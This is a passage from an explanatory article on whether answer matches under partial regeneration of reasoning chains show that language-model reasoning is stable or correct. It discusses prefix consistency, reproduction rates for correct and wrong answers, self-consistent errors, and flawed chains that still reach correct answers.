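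To see why, suppose that in the egg problem 40 percent of fresh attempts begin with "16 − 3 = 13", and 60 percent of those end in 26. Of the other attempts, 10 percent end in 26. Overall, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30 percent of attempts end in 26, so the stability of that answer is 0.3 before the first step. Four-fifths of the chains that end in 26 began with "16 − 3 = 13", so the average stability across all chains that end in 26 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 after the first step. Stability rises even though 26 is wrong, because most chains that end in 26 contain steps that lead there, and keeping those steps makes 26 more likely to recur.

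Individual chains are much less regular. Bachmann and colleagues had six models write 128 solutions to each of 30 AIME questions. They kept the correct solutions to questions that the model didn't always get right, and measured potential, which for correct chains equals answer stability, at 20 points along each chain. Depending on the model:

- 36 to 62 percent of the chains had a jump of at least 40 percentage points between neighboring points, not counting the very end.
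- 5 to 41 percent had a drop of at least 30 points, often where the model tried an approach that didn't work out.
- Only 15 to 45 percent had a curve that never fell by more than 10 points from one point to the next.

Moving the cut slightly can therefore change the result. Qwen2.5-7B was asked to write 2024 as a sum of powers of 2 and work out a set of numbers from the exponents. Its potential rose sharply when it stated that the binary form of 2024 gives the exponents, and again at the word "corresponding", just before it listed the numbers. Without that word, the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations and get the numbers wrong. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word makes the model give concrete values. Cutting the solution just before the word would give a quite different match rate from cutting it just after.

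Some chains stay unstable almost to the end. On AIME, up to 20 percent of a model's correct chains had a potential below 5 percent at the second-to-last point. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the figure was below 2 percent for all six models. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of these late rises in potential to guessing. The software will almost always record a mismatch if it cuts such a chain shortly before the answer, and a match if it cuts just after.

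A cut at a fixed fraction, such as the three-quarters that Iwase and colleagues use, also leaves varying amounts of work. Reasoning models, which write long chains before answering, sometimes find the right answer and then explore alternatives. The first three quarters may therefore already contain the answer, and a match then shows mainly that the model kept it. In a short solution, the same cut may remove the decisive calculation.

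### Is a match necessary for stability?

Ruan and colleagues call a final-answer match a necessary condition for stability, because a solution can't count as stable if its conclusion varies. They picture each stable solution in a basin, a region from which reconstruction leads back to that solution. They use the term "basin hopping" for a change in the answer, which they take to mean that the reconstruction has landed in a different basin.

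A low match rate over many regenerations means low answer stability, almost by definition. If the answer changes in 40 percent of regenerations, its stability is 0.6, however similar the rest of the text is. A low match rate also means low path stability if a path counts as the same only when the whole chain is repeated word for word. Such a chain includes the same answer, so the probability of getting the same chain can't exceed the probability of getting the same answer. Under a looser standard, the path can be stable even when the answer changes. For example, a model might repeat every step of the egg problem and then write 9 × 2 = 16 instead of 18.

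A single mismatch does not show that a chain is unstable. A chain with a stability of 0.95 fails to match once in twenty tries on average, and at least once in four tries about 19 percent of the time. Suppose 80 percent of a model's chains have a stability of 0.95 and the rest have a stability of 0.4. If each chain is tried once, mismatches from the stable chains would make up 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 percent of all tries, and mismatches from the unstable ones would make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent. A quarter of all mismatches would therefore involve a very stable chain.

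Besides this random variation, a mismatch can have several causes that have little to do with whether the original reasoning was sound.

The software may hide a step that the model rarely finds. The large jumps in potential on AIME show that such steps are common on hard problems. A mismatch then shows that the step is hard to find again, but the original chain may still be valid. Random masks also add chance, since one mask may leave "9 eggs" visible and the next may hide it. A match rate of 50 percent could come from a chain that the model always rebuilds under half of the masks and never under the other half. Researchers could check for this by running each mask several times.

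A diffusion model that reconstructs reasoning in too few passes can produce pieces that don't fit together. When Ruan and colleagues increased the number of passes to 16, the AUROC of their composite score on GSM8K rose from 0.840 to 0.873, and further passes added little. This suggests that 16 passes are enough for grade-school problems. The result is weaker evidence about mismatches, because extra passes could raise the match rates of correct and wrong chains equally and leave AUROC unchanged.

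If the software misreads one of the two answers when extracting it, it can record a mismatch between chains that agree. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Klein and Arora, 2025), a benchmark of how much results vary from run to run, tested ten prompting and search methods before and after clarifying the prompts and improving the software that reads the answers. For ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the average score over ten runs rose from 8.0 to 39.8, but the margin of error shrank only from 1.6 to 1.4. Most other methods also showed small reductions in the margin of error. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of the instability came from formatting. The drop in variation supports this only modestly, but the jump in scores suggests that many earlier failures weren't failures of reasoning. Because the prompts and the software changed together, the figures don't show how much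 each contributed.

Some tasks have more than one correct answer. In the Game of 24, one of the tasks in *ReasonBENCH*, the model has to write an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 work. A model that picks one of these at random is always right, but a program that compares the expressions from two runs records a mismatch about half the time. For such tasks, the program has to check whether each answer is valid rather than whether the two agree.

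### The same answer with different reasoning

A match is also not sufficient for path stability, because different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose a model has four equally likely ways of solving the egg problem, and all of them give 18. Its answer stability is 1, but two runs take the same route only a quarter of the time.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured this kind of gap in language models that grade other models' output. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same models then judged each text by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it stayed within 200 words, and briefly justifying each answer. Each judge evaluated each text 90 times at temperature 0, the setting at which output should vary least.

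Average agreement between runs on the verdict was 99.30 to 99.99 percent, depending on the scenario and the type of question. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the main number, quotation or assertion from each one and grouped those that were nearly identical in meaning. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. The table gives some of the results, averaged over all combinations of judge and writer.

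| What the judge had to check | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19.4% |
| The career statement is within its word limit | 29.8% |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35.2% |
| The review has a constructive tone | 70.9% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83.3% |
| The review has at least two project examples | 95.9% |
| The review contains a required phrase about growth | 99.2% |

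The word counts are the clearest case. A text has only one correct count, so the share of runs that state it can't exceed the largest group's share. If the grouping separates numbers as intended, at least four-fifths of the stated counts for the reviews were wrong on average. The verdicts still matched because they depend only on which side of the limit the count falls. A judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next answers "yes" both times.

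The low figures for tone and style are harder to interpret, because a judge might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be good evidence. Shergadwala also set the grouping threshold strictly enough that 155 and 156 would count as different, which may have split some paraphrases. Measured stability also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word question, reasoning stability was 33.4 percent in sets of five runs but 19.4 percent over all 90. With five runs, the largest group always holds at least 20 percent, so short experiments make reasons look more stable than they are.

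The near-perfect agreement on verdicts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that almost always answers "yes" will almost always agree with itself. On one question, raw agreement was 99.80 percent, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.523. Shergadwala considers such low values a statistical artifact of lopsided verdicts and prefers a different correction, which gave 0.996. Whichever correction is used, a lopsided yes-or-no verdict had few chances to change in this experiment. A numerical answer should be more sensitive to changes in the reasoning, because it usually depends on the exact intermediate results.

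The experiment shows that a verdict can be stable even when the stated reasons change. It doesn't establish Shergadwala's claim that the judges invent evidence after the fact to support a verdict, since the format lists the justification before the verdict and nobody intervened on either one.

The reasoning text can also stay similar across runs when the final answers differ. Şenol and colleagues scored answer consistency and the similarity of the reasoning text separately, using seven models, 975 questions and three runs per question at a temperature of 0.7. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Every model scored higher on text similarity (0.823 to 0.930 across models) than on answer consistency (0.490 to 0.781).

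Şenol and colleagues take this to mean that the content of the reasoning is more stable than the answer. But the two scales aren't comparable, because one counts exact agreements and the other gives partial credit for related words. Two attempts at the same question share much of their vocabulary. For example, Ruan and colleagues estimate that "The answer is 18 dollars" and "The answer is 81 dollars" would score about 0.85 on semantic similarity.

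The correlation between the two scores is more informative. It was 0.458 across 28 combinations of model and dataset, so differences in one score account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.458² ≈ 0.21). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an answer consistency of 0.938 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 0.403, but their text similarities were 0.903 and 0.876. Text similarity alone would barely have revealed the gap in consistency, though extraction errors may explain part of that gap.

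Both studies repeated the whole task from the start, so they don't show how often the answer matches without the reasoning, or the reverse, when a model rebuilds only part of a chain. To measure that, researchers should compare only the regenerated parts. If the software keeps the first three quarters of a chain, the reconstructed text shares at least that much with the original, and comparing the two full texts would make almost any path look stable.

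## How much more likely is a reproduced answer to be correct?

A match is evidence that an answer is correct only if the model reproduces correct answers more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues measured both rates for prefix consistency, their version of final-answer match in which the model rewrites the last quarter of each chain.

The experiments tested five reasoning models with downloadable weights on one set of science problems (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and three sets of contest mathematics problems: AIME 2025, Brumo 2025 and the February 2026 round of HMMT, a tournament for high-school students. Each model wrote 128 reasoning chains per question (64 for Ministral3-14B) and regenerated the end of each chain once.

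### Reproduction rates for correct and wrong answers

Let a be the original answer, ã the regenerated answer and a* the reference answer. The two reproduction rates are

r_C = P(ã = a | a = a*)

r_W = P(ã = a | a ≠ a*)

r_C is the probability that an originally correct answer recurs, and r_W is the probability that an originally wrong one does. Each table entry gives r_C and then r_W, in percent.

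| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

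Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 7 to 60 percentage points. These are averages, so they are consistent with the stable_N curves of Bachmann and colleagues, in which some individual wrong answers were as stable as correct ones.

These gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.537 to 0.801, most around 0.7. Iwase and colleagues also tested five other signals, all based on the model's token probabilities or on its ratings of its own answers. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. On FrontierScience with GPT-OSS-120B, its AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.570 for the best of the other signals. Three of the five exceptions involved Nemotron2-9B, for which P(True) worked better. P(True) is the probability that the model says "yes" when asked whether its answer is right.

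### From a match to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the two rates into the probability that a matched answer is correct. Let p be the probability that the original answer is correct before anyone runs the check. Then

P(correct | match) = p · r_C / (p · r_C + (1 − p) · r_W)

On FrontierScience, 33.8 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were correct, so 1,000 chains would include 338 correct ones and 662 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, the model would reproduce the answers of about 223 correct chains (338 × 0.660) and 148 wrong ones (662 × 0.223). The original answer would therefore be correct in 60 percent of the 371 matches, compared with 18 percent of the 629 mismatches (115 chains).

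The same calculation gives quite different results elsewhere:

| Model and benchmark | Before the check | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. A match multiplies these odds by r_C / r_W. For GPT-OSS-120B, this factor is about 3.0 on FrontierScience but only 1.5 on AIME, where the model also reproduces most of its wrong answers. A mismatch multiplies the odds by (1 − r_C) / (1 − r_W), which is 0.12 for the same model on AIME, so the check is much better there at raising doubt about an answer than at confirming one. For Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience, the factors are 1.2 for a match and 0.88 for a mismatch,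 so neither changes the odds much.

Across the 20 combinations, a match multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by between 1.2 and 4.9, with a median of about 2.1. Doubling the odds helps in choosing among several answers, but it won't make an improbable answer probable. For example, it raises a 10 percent chance of being correct to about 18 percent.

These differences may not show up in AUROC, because it depends on the gap between the rates, whereas the factor depends on their ratio. GPT-OSS-20B has a higher AUROC on AIME (0.726) than on FrontierScience (0.707), but a match multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 2.1 on AIME and by 4.0 on FrontierScience.

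### Why the calculation is only illustrative

The 0.338 is an average over all 100 FrontierScience problems, but Iwase and colleagues could calculate the reproduction rates only for problems with at least one correct and one wrong chain. GPT-OSS-120B had 73 of those. On each of the other 27, its chains were either all correct or all wrong. If they were wrong on all 27, the share of correct chains on the 73 mixed problems would be 33.8 / 73, or 0.46, and a match would raise the probability that a chain is correct to 0.72. If they were correct on all 27, the share would be 0.09 and a match would raise the probability to 0.23. The real values lie between these extremes.

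The published averages also weight each problem equally, however many correct chains it has. But r_C rises steeply as questions get easier, while r_W changes little. For GPT-OSS-120B on science problems, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of correct chains multiplies the odds of reproducing a correct answer by about 1.5. A match is therefore weaker evidence than the average rates suggest on questions the model usually gets wrong, and stronger evidence on questions it usually gets right. Someone with a single new question doesn't know p or the two rates for that question.

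Errors in judging whether answers are equivalent also affect the rates. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged equivalence instead of the models themselves, AUROC on FrontierScience rose from 0.719 to 0.778 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.537 to 0.603 for Nemotron2-9B. For Nemotron2-9B, this widens the gap from about 7 points to about 21, so part of its poor result came from its weakness as a judge.

Regenerated answers were about as accurate on average as the original ones, and in the few combinations with a clear difference they were usually less accurate. If overall accuracy stays the same, then when the two answers don't match, the new one is as likely to be correct as the old one. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, each would have about an 18 percent chance of being correct.

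### When matches can correct a majority vote

Iwase and colleagues developed the check mainly to improve majority voting. Each chain contributes a pair of answers, the original and the regenerated one. An answer that appears twice in a pair gets more weight than one that appears once, 8 times more in the version that worked best on the hardest problems.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a question with only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. Let π be the probability that a fresh chain gives the correct answer, and assume that r_C is greater than r_W and that r_W is greater than 0. As the number of chains grows, the weighted vote settles on the correct answer if and only if

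π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

An ordinary majority vote needs π > 1/2. Since r_W is smaller than r_C, the threshold for the weighted vote is always lower.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that a mismatched pair contains the correct answer and the wrong answer once each, with equal weight, so its votes cancel and only matched pairs affect the result. A share π · r_C of all pairs match on the correct answer, and a share (1 − π) · r_W match on the wrong one. The correct answer wins if the first share is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the threshold. By Bayes' rule, this condition holds exactly when a matched answer is more likely to be correct than wrong.

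With the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the threshold is 0.223 / (0.660 + 0.223), or about 0.25. The weighted vote could select the correct answer even if only 30 percent of chains reached it. With Nemotron2-9B's rates, the threshold is 0.45, so few questions would benefit.

Most real questions have many possible wrong answers. If only matched answers receive votes, the correct answer wins when more chains give and reproduce it than give and reproduce any single wrong answer. A model meets this condition more easily when its errors are spread over many answers. The condition held for 64 percent of the mixed FrontierScience problems with GPT-OSS-120B and 36 percent with Nemotron2-9B.

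With a limit of one million tokens, the 8-to-1 vote raised accuracy on FrontierScience by a modest 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points over majority voting for four of the models, and lowered it slightly for Nemotron2-9B. The larger benefit was efficiency, as the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens across the 20 combinations to come within a small margin of majority voting's best accuracy.

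### Errors in the part that the software keeps

Wrong answers recur for several reasons, one of which is specific to partial regeneration. If the mistake is in the retained part of the chain, like the line about 13 eggs in the egg problem, the model starts from it again. Iwase and colleagues observed that regeneration typically doesn't repair flawed reasoning. The model continues with similar reasoning, although it may reach a different wrong answer.

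Their tests of earlier cuts with GPT-OSS-20B support this explanation. On AIME, keeping 25 rather than 75 percent of each chain lowered r_W from 42.6 to 17.1 percent. The rate for correct answers fell less, from 87.8 to 73.0 percent. Much of the recurrence of wrong answers therefore depended on text between the 25 and 75 percent points of the chain.

An earlier cut can make each match more informative even if AUROC stays about the same. On FrontierScience, it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's match rate from 55.4 to 45.0 percent for correct answers and from 14.0 to 5.9 percent for incorrect ones. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.707 to 0.696, but the factor for a match rose from 4.0 to 7.6. This model answered 27.6 percent of the problems correctly, so by the same illustrative calculation a match would raise the probability of correctness to 0.74 instead of 0.60. There would be fewer matches, and each regeneration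 would use about three times as many tokens.

An earlier cut doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in almost every attempt at the question. For example, it may misread the sentence about the eggs Janet uses for baking, or it may have learned a common misconception or a shortcut that doesn't apply. Independent samples are a better way to study such errors because they share no reasoning text.

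### Agreement among independent samples

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited this kind of agreement using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran the models, drawing 50 answers per question in each run. Agreement is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. The questions came from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

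On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.8 or more in 77 percent of runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those runs, compared with 52 percent of all runs, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its error rate was 28 percent at high agreement and 42 percent overall, so high agreement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9.

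The 48 percent figure applies to one model on one benchmark. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions from April 2025, using 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), although both models were right on 48 percent of the questions. Some GPQA questions also seem to have wrong reference answers, so a few answers counted as errors may have been right.

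Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The content of that answer stayed the same across the orders for only 35 percent of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 each chose option D about 15 percent of the time, whatever D contained. Partial regeneration keeps the options in the same order, so a preference for certain positions could produce matches in that method too.

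Other errors recur even across models from different companies. A set of 46 GPQA questions included 15 that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and the two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of these. Ding estimates that chance alone would produce the same choice in about 31 percent of such cases, given how often each model chose each wrong option. The sample is small, but it suggests that some errors come from misconceptions the models share or from flaws in the questions. In those cases, repeating the check with a second model would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

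Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on financial questions. They mostly measured agreement across variants of a question, such as rewordings or reordered options, rather than across repeated samples of the same text. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60 percent had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 77.7 percent of these highly consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

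Although 60 percent of wrong answers were consistent, only 5.8 percent of consistent answers were wrong, because the models were right most of the time and nearly all of their answers were consistent. The error rate was 8.7 percent over all answers and 34 percent among inconsistent ones. High consistency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, as a match did for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. Here too, disagreement was more informative than agreement.

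### Self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, which they call a self-consistent error. As Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, they drew fifteen samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if the answer from greedy decoding was wrong and all fifteen samples had the same meaning as that answer. Such errors did not become rarer in larger models.

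Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning, could detect errors. Its AUROC was 0.882 for errors that varied between samples but 0.461, worse than chance, for self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples for a self-consistent error don't vary in meaning. No correct answer can therefore have lower entropy, and some have higher entropy because their samples do vary.

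A model's samples may agree on a wrong answer because each one is independently likely to give that answer. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 90 percent of the time, about 45 out of 50 independent samples will agree on it. Something else may also link the samples within one run, such as that run's prompt.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement the first possibility explains. They took runs in which the most frequent answer was wrong. For each question, they used the model's other runs on that question to estimate its accuracy and how likely it was to give each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. Their measure, coverage, is the agreement in the simulated wrong runs divided by the agreement in the real ones.

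In Ding's data for the GPT-4.1 family, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. Coverage was close to 1 on both benchmarks for five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models that Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran themselves. A simulation that spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong options reproduced only about a third to a half of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data, so preferences for particular wrong answers account for much of it.

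The difference between the two groups of models may come from how they were run rather than how they err. All the GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's participants, while all the open-weight models ran under one fixed procedure. When the simulation let preferences vary between runs, it more than accounted for the agreement left unexplained on AIME, and the participants' different prompts could have caused such variation. The method also doesn't identify the source of a preference, which could be a misconception, the position of an option or a flaw in the question.

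### Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike

Ding did not test models trained to reason at length, the kind in which Iwase and colleagues measured prefix consistency. Althoubi tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can both answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and compared each model's answers in the two modes. The weights, prompt and sampling settings stayed the same, and each model answered every question eight times in each mode.

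For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the model's samples, are the same. With n wrong answers in total, of which n_a give the particular answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. If five wrong answers to the egg problem are 26, 26, 26, 20 and 32, C is (3 × 2) / (5 × 4), or 0.3.

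Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks, with a median increase of 0.133. With Qwen3-8B, C rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500 and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA-Diamond. The option order was the same in both modes, so a fixed preference for certain positions can't explain the increase.

The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two averages covered different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions with at least two errors in each mode. One combination had too few such questions, and C rose in the other nine. Ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights and each has large uncertainty. But the direction was the same for both models on every benchmark.

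Agreement was not necessarily less trustworthy overall when the models reasoned, because the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. In terms of Bayes' rule, reasoning raised the prior probability that an answer was correct, but it made agreement weaker evidence on the questions where the model still failed, because the remaining wrong answers were more alike.

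### Fresh samples and partial regeneration

The audits measured agreement between independent answers, so they don't give values for r_W. The nearest equivalent would be the reproduction rate with none of the chain kept. For a wrong answer, that rate is the probability that a fresh sample is also wrong, multiplied by the probability that two wrong answers match. If a model is wrong 60 percent of the time on a question and half of all pairs of wrong answers match, a fresh sample repeats the original wrong answer 30 percent of the time on average.

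If a wrong answer recurs much more often after partial regeneration than in fresh samples, the retained text probably contains the cause. But if a wrong answer such as 26 recurs about 90 percent of the time in both tests, the cause is in how the model handles the question. A correct answer to an easy question would show the same pattern, so neither kind of agreement distinguishes this error from a correct answer.

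An ordinary vote already provides some of the information in a match. Suppose 34 percent of a model's fresh samples are correct and no single wrong answer makes up more than 10 percent. A fresh sample, with no text kept, would then repeat a correct answer at least 3.4 times as often as any given wrong one. That exceeds the factor of 3.0 for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, so a large gap between r_C and r_W does not prove that the retained reasoning helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. Weighted voting's accuracy gain over plain voting, a few percentage points, is better evidence that matches add something.

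The main advantage of partial regeneration is that it uses fewer tokens. With three quarters of the chain kept, a second answer takes roughly a quarter of the tokens of a fresh one. For GPT-OSS-20B, a match was stronger evidence when the software kept less of the chain, but at a fixed token budget the default cut was close to the best setting on the three mathematics contests. On FrontierScience, where the model was right least often, earlier cuts with several regenerations per chain gave higher accuracy once the budget reached a million tokens.

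## Why can flawed reasoning pass the check?

A solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in both the numerator and the denominator and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid because digits aren't factors. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story about this cancellation happening in a university probability course.

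Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the exact condition for the trick to work. In base ten, let the numerator have the digits a and b, and the denominator the digits b and c. Striking out b leaves the value of the fraction unchanged if

(10a + b) · c = a · (10b + c)

For 16/64, both sides equal 64. For 12/24, the left side is 48 and the right side is 24, so striking out the 2s gives 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. The trick works for only four of the 720 such fractions whose three digits are nonzero and not all equal: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

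Suppose a model strikes out digits in its original chain, and software then hides that step and has the model write it again. The result depends on the fraction and on the method the model uses the second time:

| Fraction | Original answer | Model strikes out digits again | Model divides properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 | 1/4 (correct) | 1/4, match = 1 | 1/4, match = 1 |
| 12/24 | 1/4 (wrong) | 1/4, match = 1 | 1/2, match = 0 |

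On 12/24, the check can expose the false rule if the model finds the proper method. On 16/64, both methods produce a match.

### Why the score can't separate the two chains

The score depends only on the original and regenerated answers, so any two chains with the same pair of answers get the same score, whatever their steps. For example, one chain might simplify 16/64 by dividing both numbers by 16, and another by wrongly striking out the sixes. If the original and regenerated answers are 1/4 for both chains, both score 1, and no threshold or later processing of the score can distinguish them.

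When the original answer is correct, any correct regenerated answer matches it. If the model drops the original chain's false rule and divides properly, the software records a match even though the model has repaired the reasoning. A model that is good at fractions will therefore match the answer from its own flawed chain more reliably than a model that is bad at them.

### Routes from a flaw to a correct answer

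Flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer in several ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts 131 flaws in correct-answer solutions by a small Qwen model into six types. One type, numerical coincidence, accounts for 22 cases and is illustrated by 16/64, where striking out the sixes happens to give the correct value, 1/4. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for four kinds of flaw: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. Neither study regenerated parts of these solutions to see whether the answers recurred, so we can only infer how regeneration would affect each kind of flaw.

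Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer when its errors cancel. Suppose a chain simplifies 16/64 by dividing both numbers by 8, but writes 4 and 16 instead of 2 and 8. The result, 4/16, still equals 1/4 because both numbers are twice what they should be. Regenerating the rest of the chain can expose the errors if the cut falls between them. The model then continues from "16 ÷ 8 = 4", correctly computes 64 ÷ 8 = 8, and gets 4/8 = 1/2, which doesn't match the original answer. If the software keeps both errors or neither, the model will probably reach 1/4 again. Cancelling errors should therefore lower the match rate only for some cuts.

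A chain can also jump to an answer that the model remembers or guesses. It might try several ways of simplifying 16/64, fail each time, and then state 1/4 without deriving it. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* is named after such jumps, which make up 21 of the 131 cases. To test whether memory was involved, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. They included the correct answer for 83 percent of the solutions with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of the other flawed solutions. This correlation fits the idea that the model remembered the answers, but does not prove it. A list of 64 candidates may also contain a correct answer that the model never memorized.

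How often an answer recurs depends partly on whether the model remembered it or guessed it. A remembered answer is tied to the question, which the software never hides, so masking the chain won't remove the answer. It could recur even more reliably than an answer the model has to derive through a long calculation. A lucky guess recurs only when the model makes the same guess again, which may be rare. For example, when the small model described earlier arrived at 80 without support, most continuations of its chain ended in another answer.

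Iwase and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models appeared to settle on an answer before the written reasoning ended. In one, cutting the reasoning short and forcing an early answer often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. If a model has already settled on its answer, the regenerated steps can be good or bad without affecting whether the answers match.

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) inserted a few stray tokens into a question, choosing them to disrupt the model's reasoning while preserving its correct answer. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave the correct answer, 16, but its reasoning added 2 balloons for a nonexistent fourth child and reached 18.

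In this experiment, however, the model had to give its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have influenced the answer. The result doesn't show how often one is correct and the other is flawed when the reasoning comes first. It may be more relevant to diffusion models, which can fill in the answer before the steps, or rebuild the steps around a copy of the answer that was left unmasked.

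Some errors have no effect on the conclusion. A chain that simplifies 16/64 might include the false claim that the greatest common factor is 8, when it is 16, then correctly divide by 8 to get 2/8 and by 2 to get 1/4. *Curing "Miracle Steps"* has 15 cases of this type, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. These chains should therefore match the reference answer about as often as valid ones.

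Arguments with gaps can also pass the check. In 34 cases from the same sample, the model used an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21, it generalized from a few examples, and in 18 it relied on an unproved assumption that happened to hold. Regeneration may well leave the same gap. If the model fills the gap instead, the answer stays the same because the missing condition or assumption was true.

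Whether minor errors make a chain flawed depends partly on the definition. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their annotators ignore small mistakes that didn't affect the answer, while *Curing "Miracle Steps"* puts errors with no effect in a separate category. A study that counts such errors as flaws will probably find a higher rate of matching answers among flawed chains than a study that ignores them.

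### Errors that the model repairs

A model can also make an error and later correct it without saying so. For example, it might write 16/64 = 2/6 and then continue with 2/8 = 1/4, as if the 6 had been an 8. If the software cuts the chain after 2/6, the model may make the same correction and match the answer of 1/4, or it may simplify 2/6 to 1/3 and fail to match.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how often models recover from errors in their chains. They chose problems that nine reasoning models could all solve, including 600 in mathematics, and collected each model's correct solutions. They cut each solution short at five different points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and altered the text before each cut. Some alterations added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, written by another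 model. The original model then continued each altered chain eight times.

Since the original answers were correct, any continuation that ends correctly counts as a match. In most settings, more than half of the continuations for nearly every problem still ended correctly. Larger models recovered more often, and early errors did more damage than late ones. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help the models recover. Recovery could also make the chain much longer, more than tripling its length after some disruptions, but the match score doesn't reflect this sign of trouble.

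This is good evidence that the final answer can match even when the retained text contains a false step. It is weaker evidence about models' own errors, because a planted error may be easier for a model to detect than one it would be likely to generate. If a model openly retracts an error and then solves the problem properly, many readers would call the complete chain valid.

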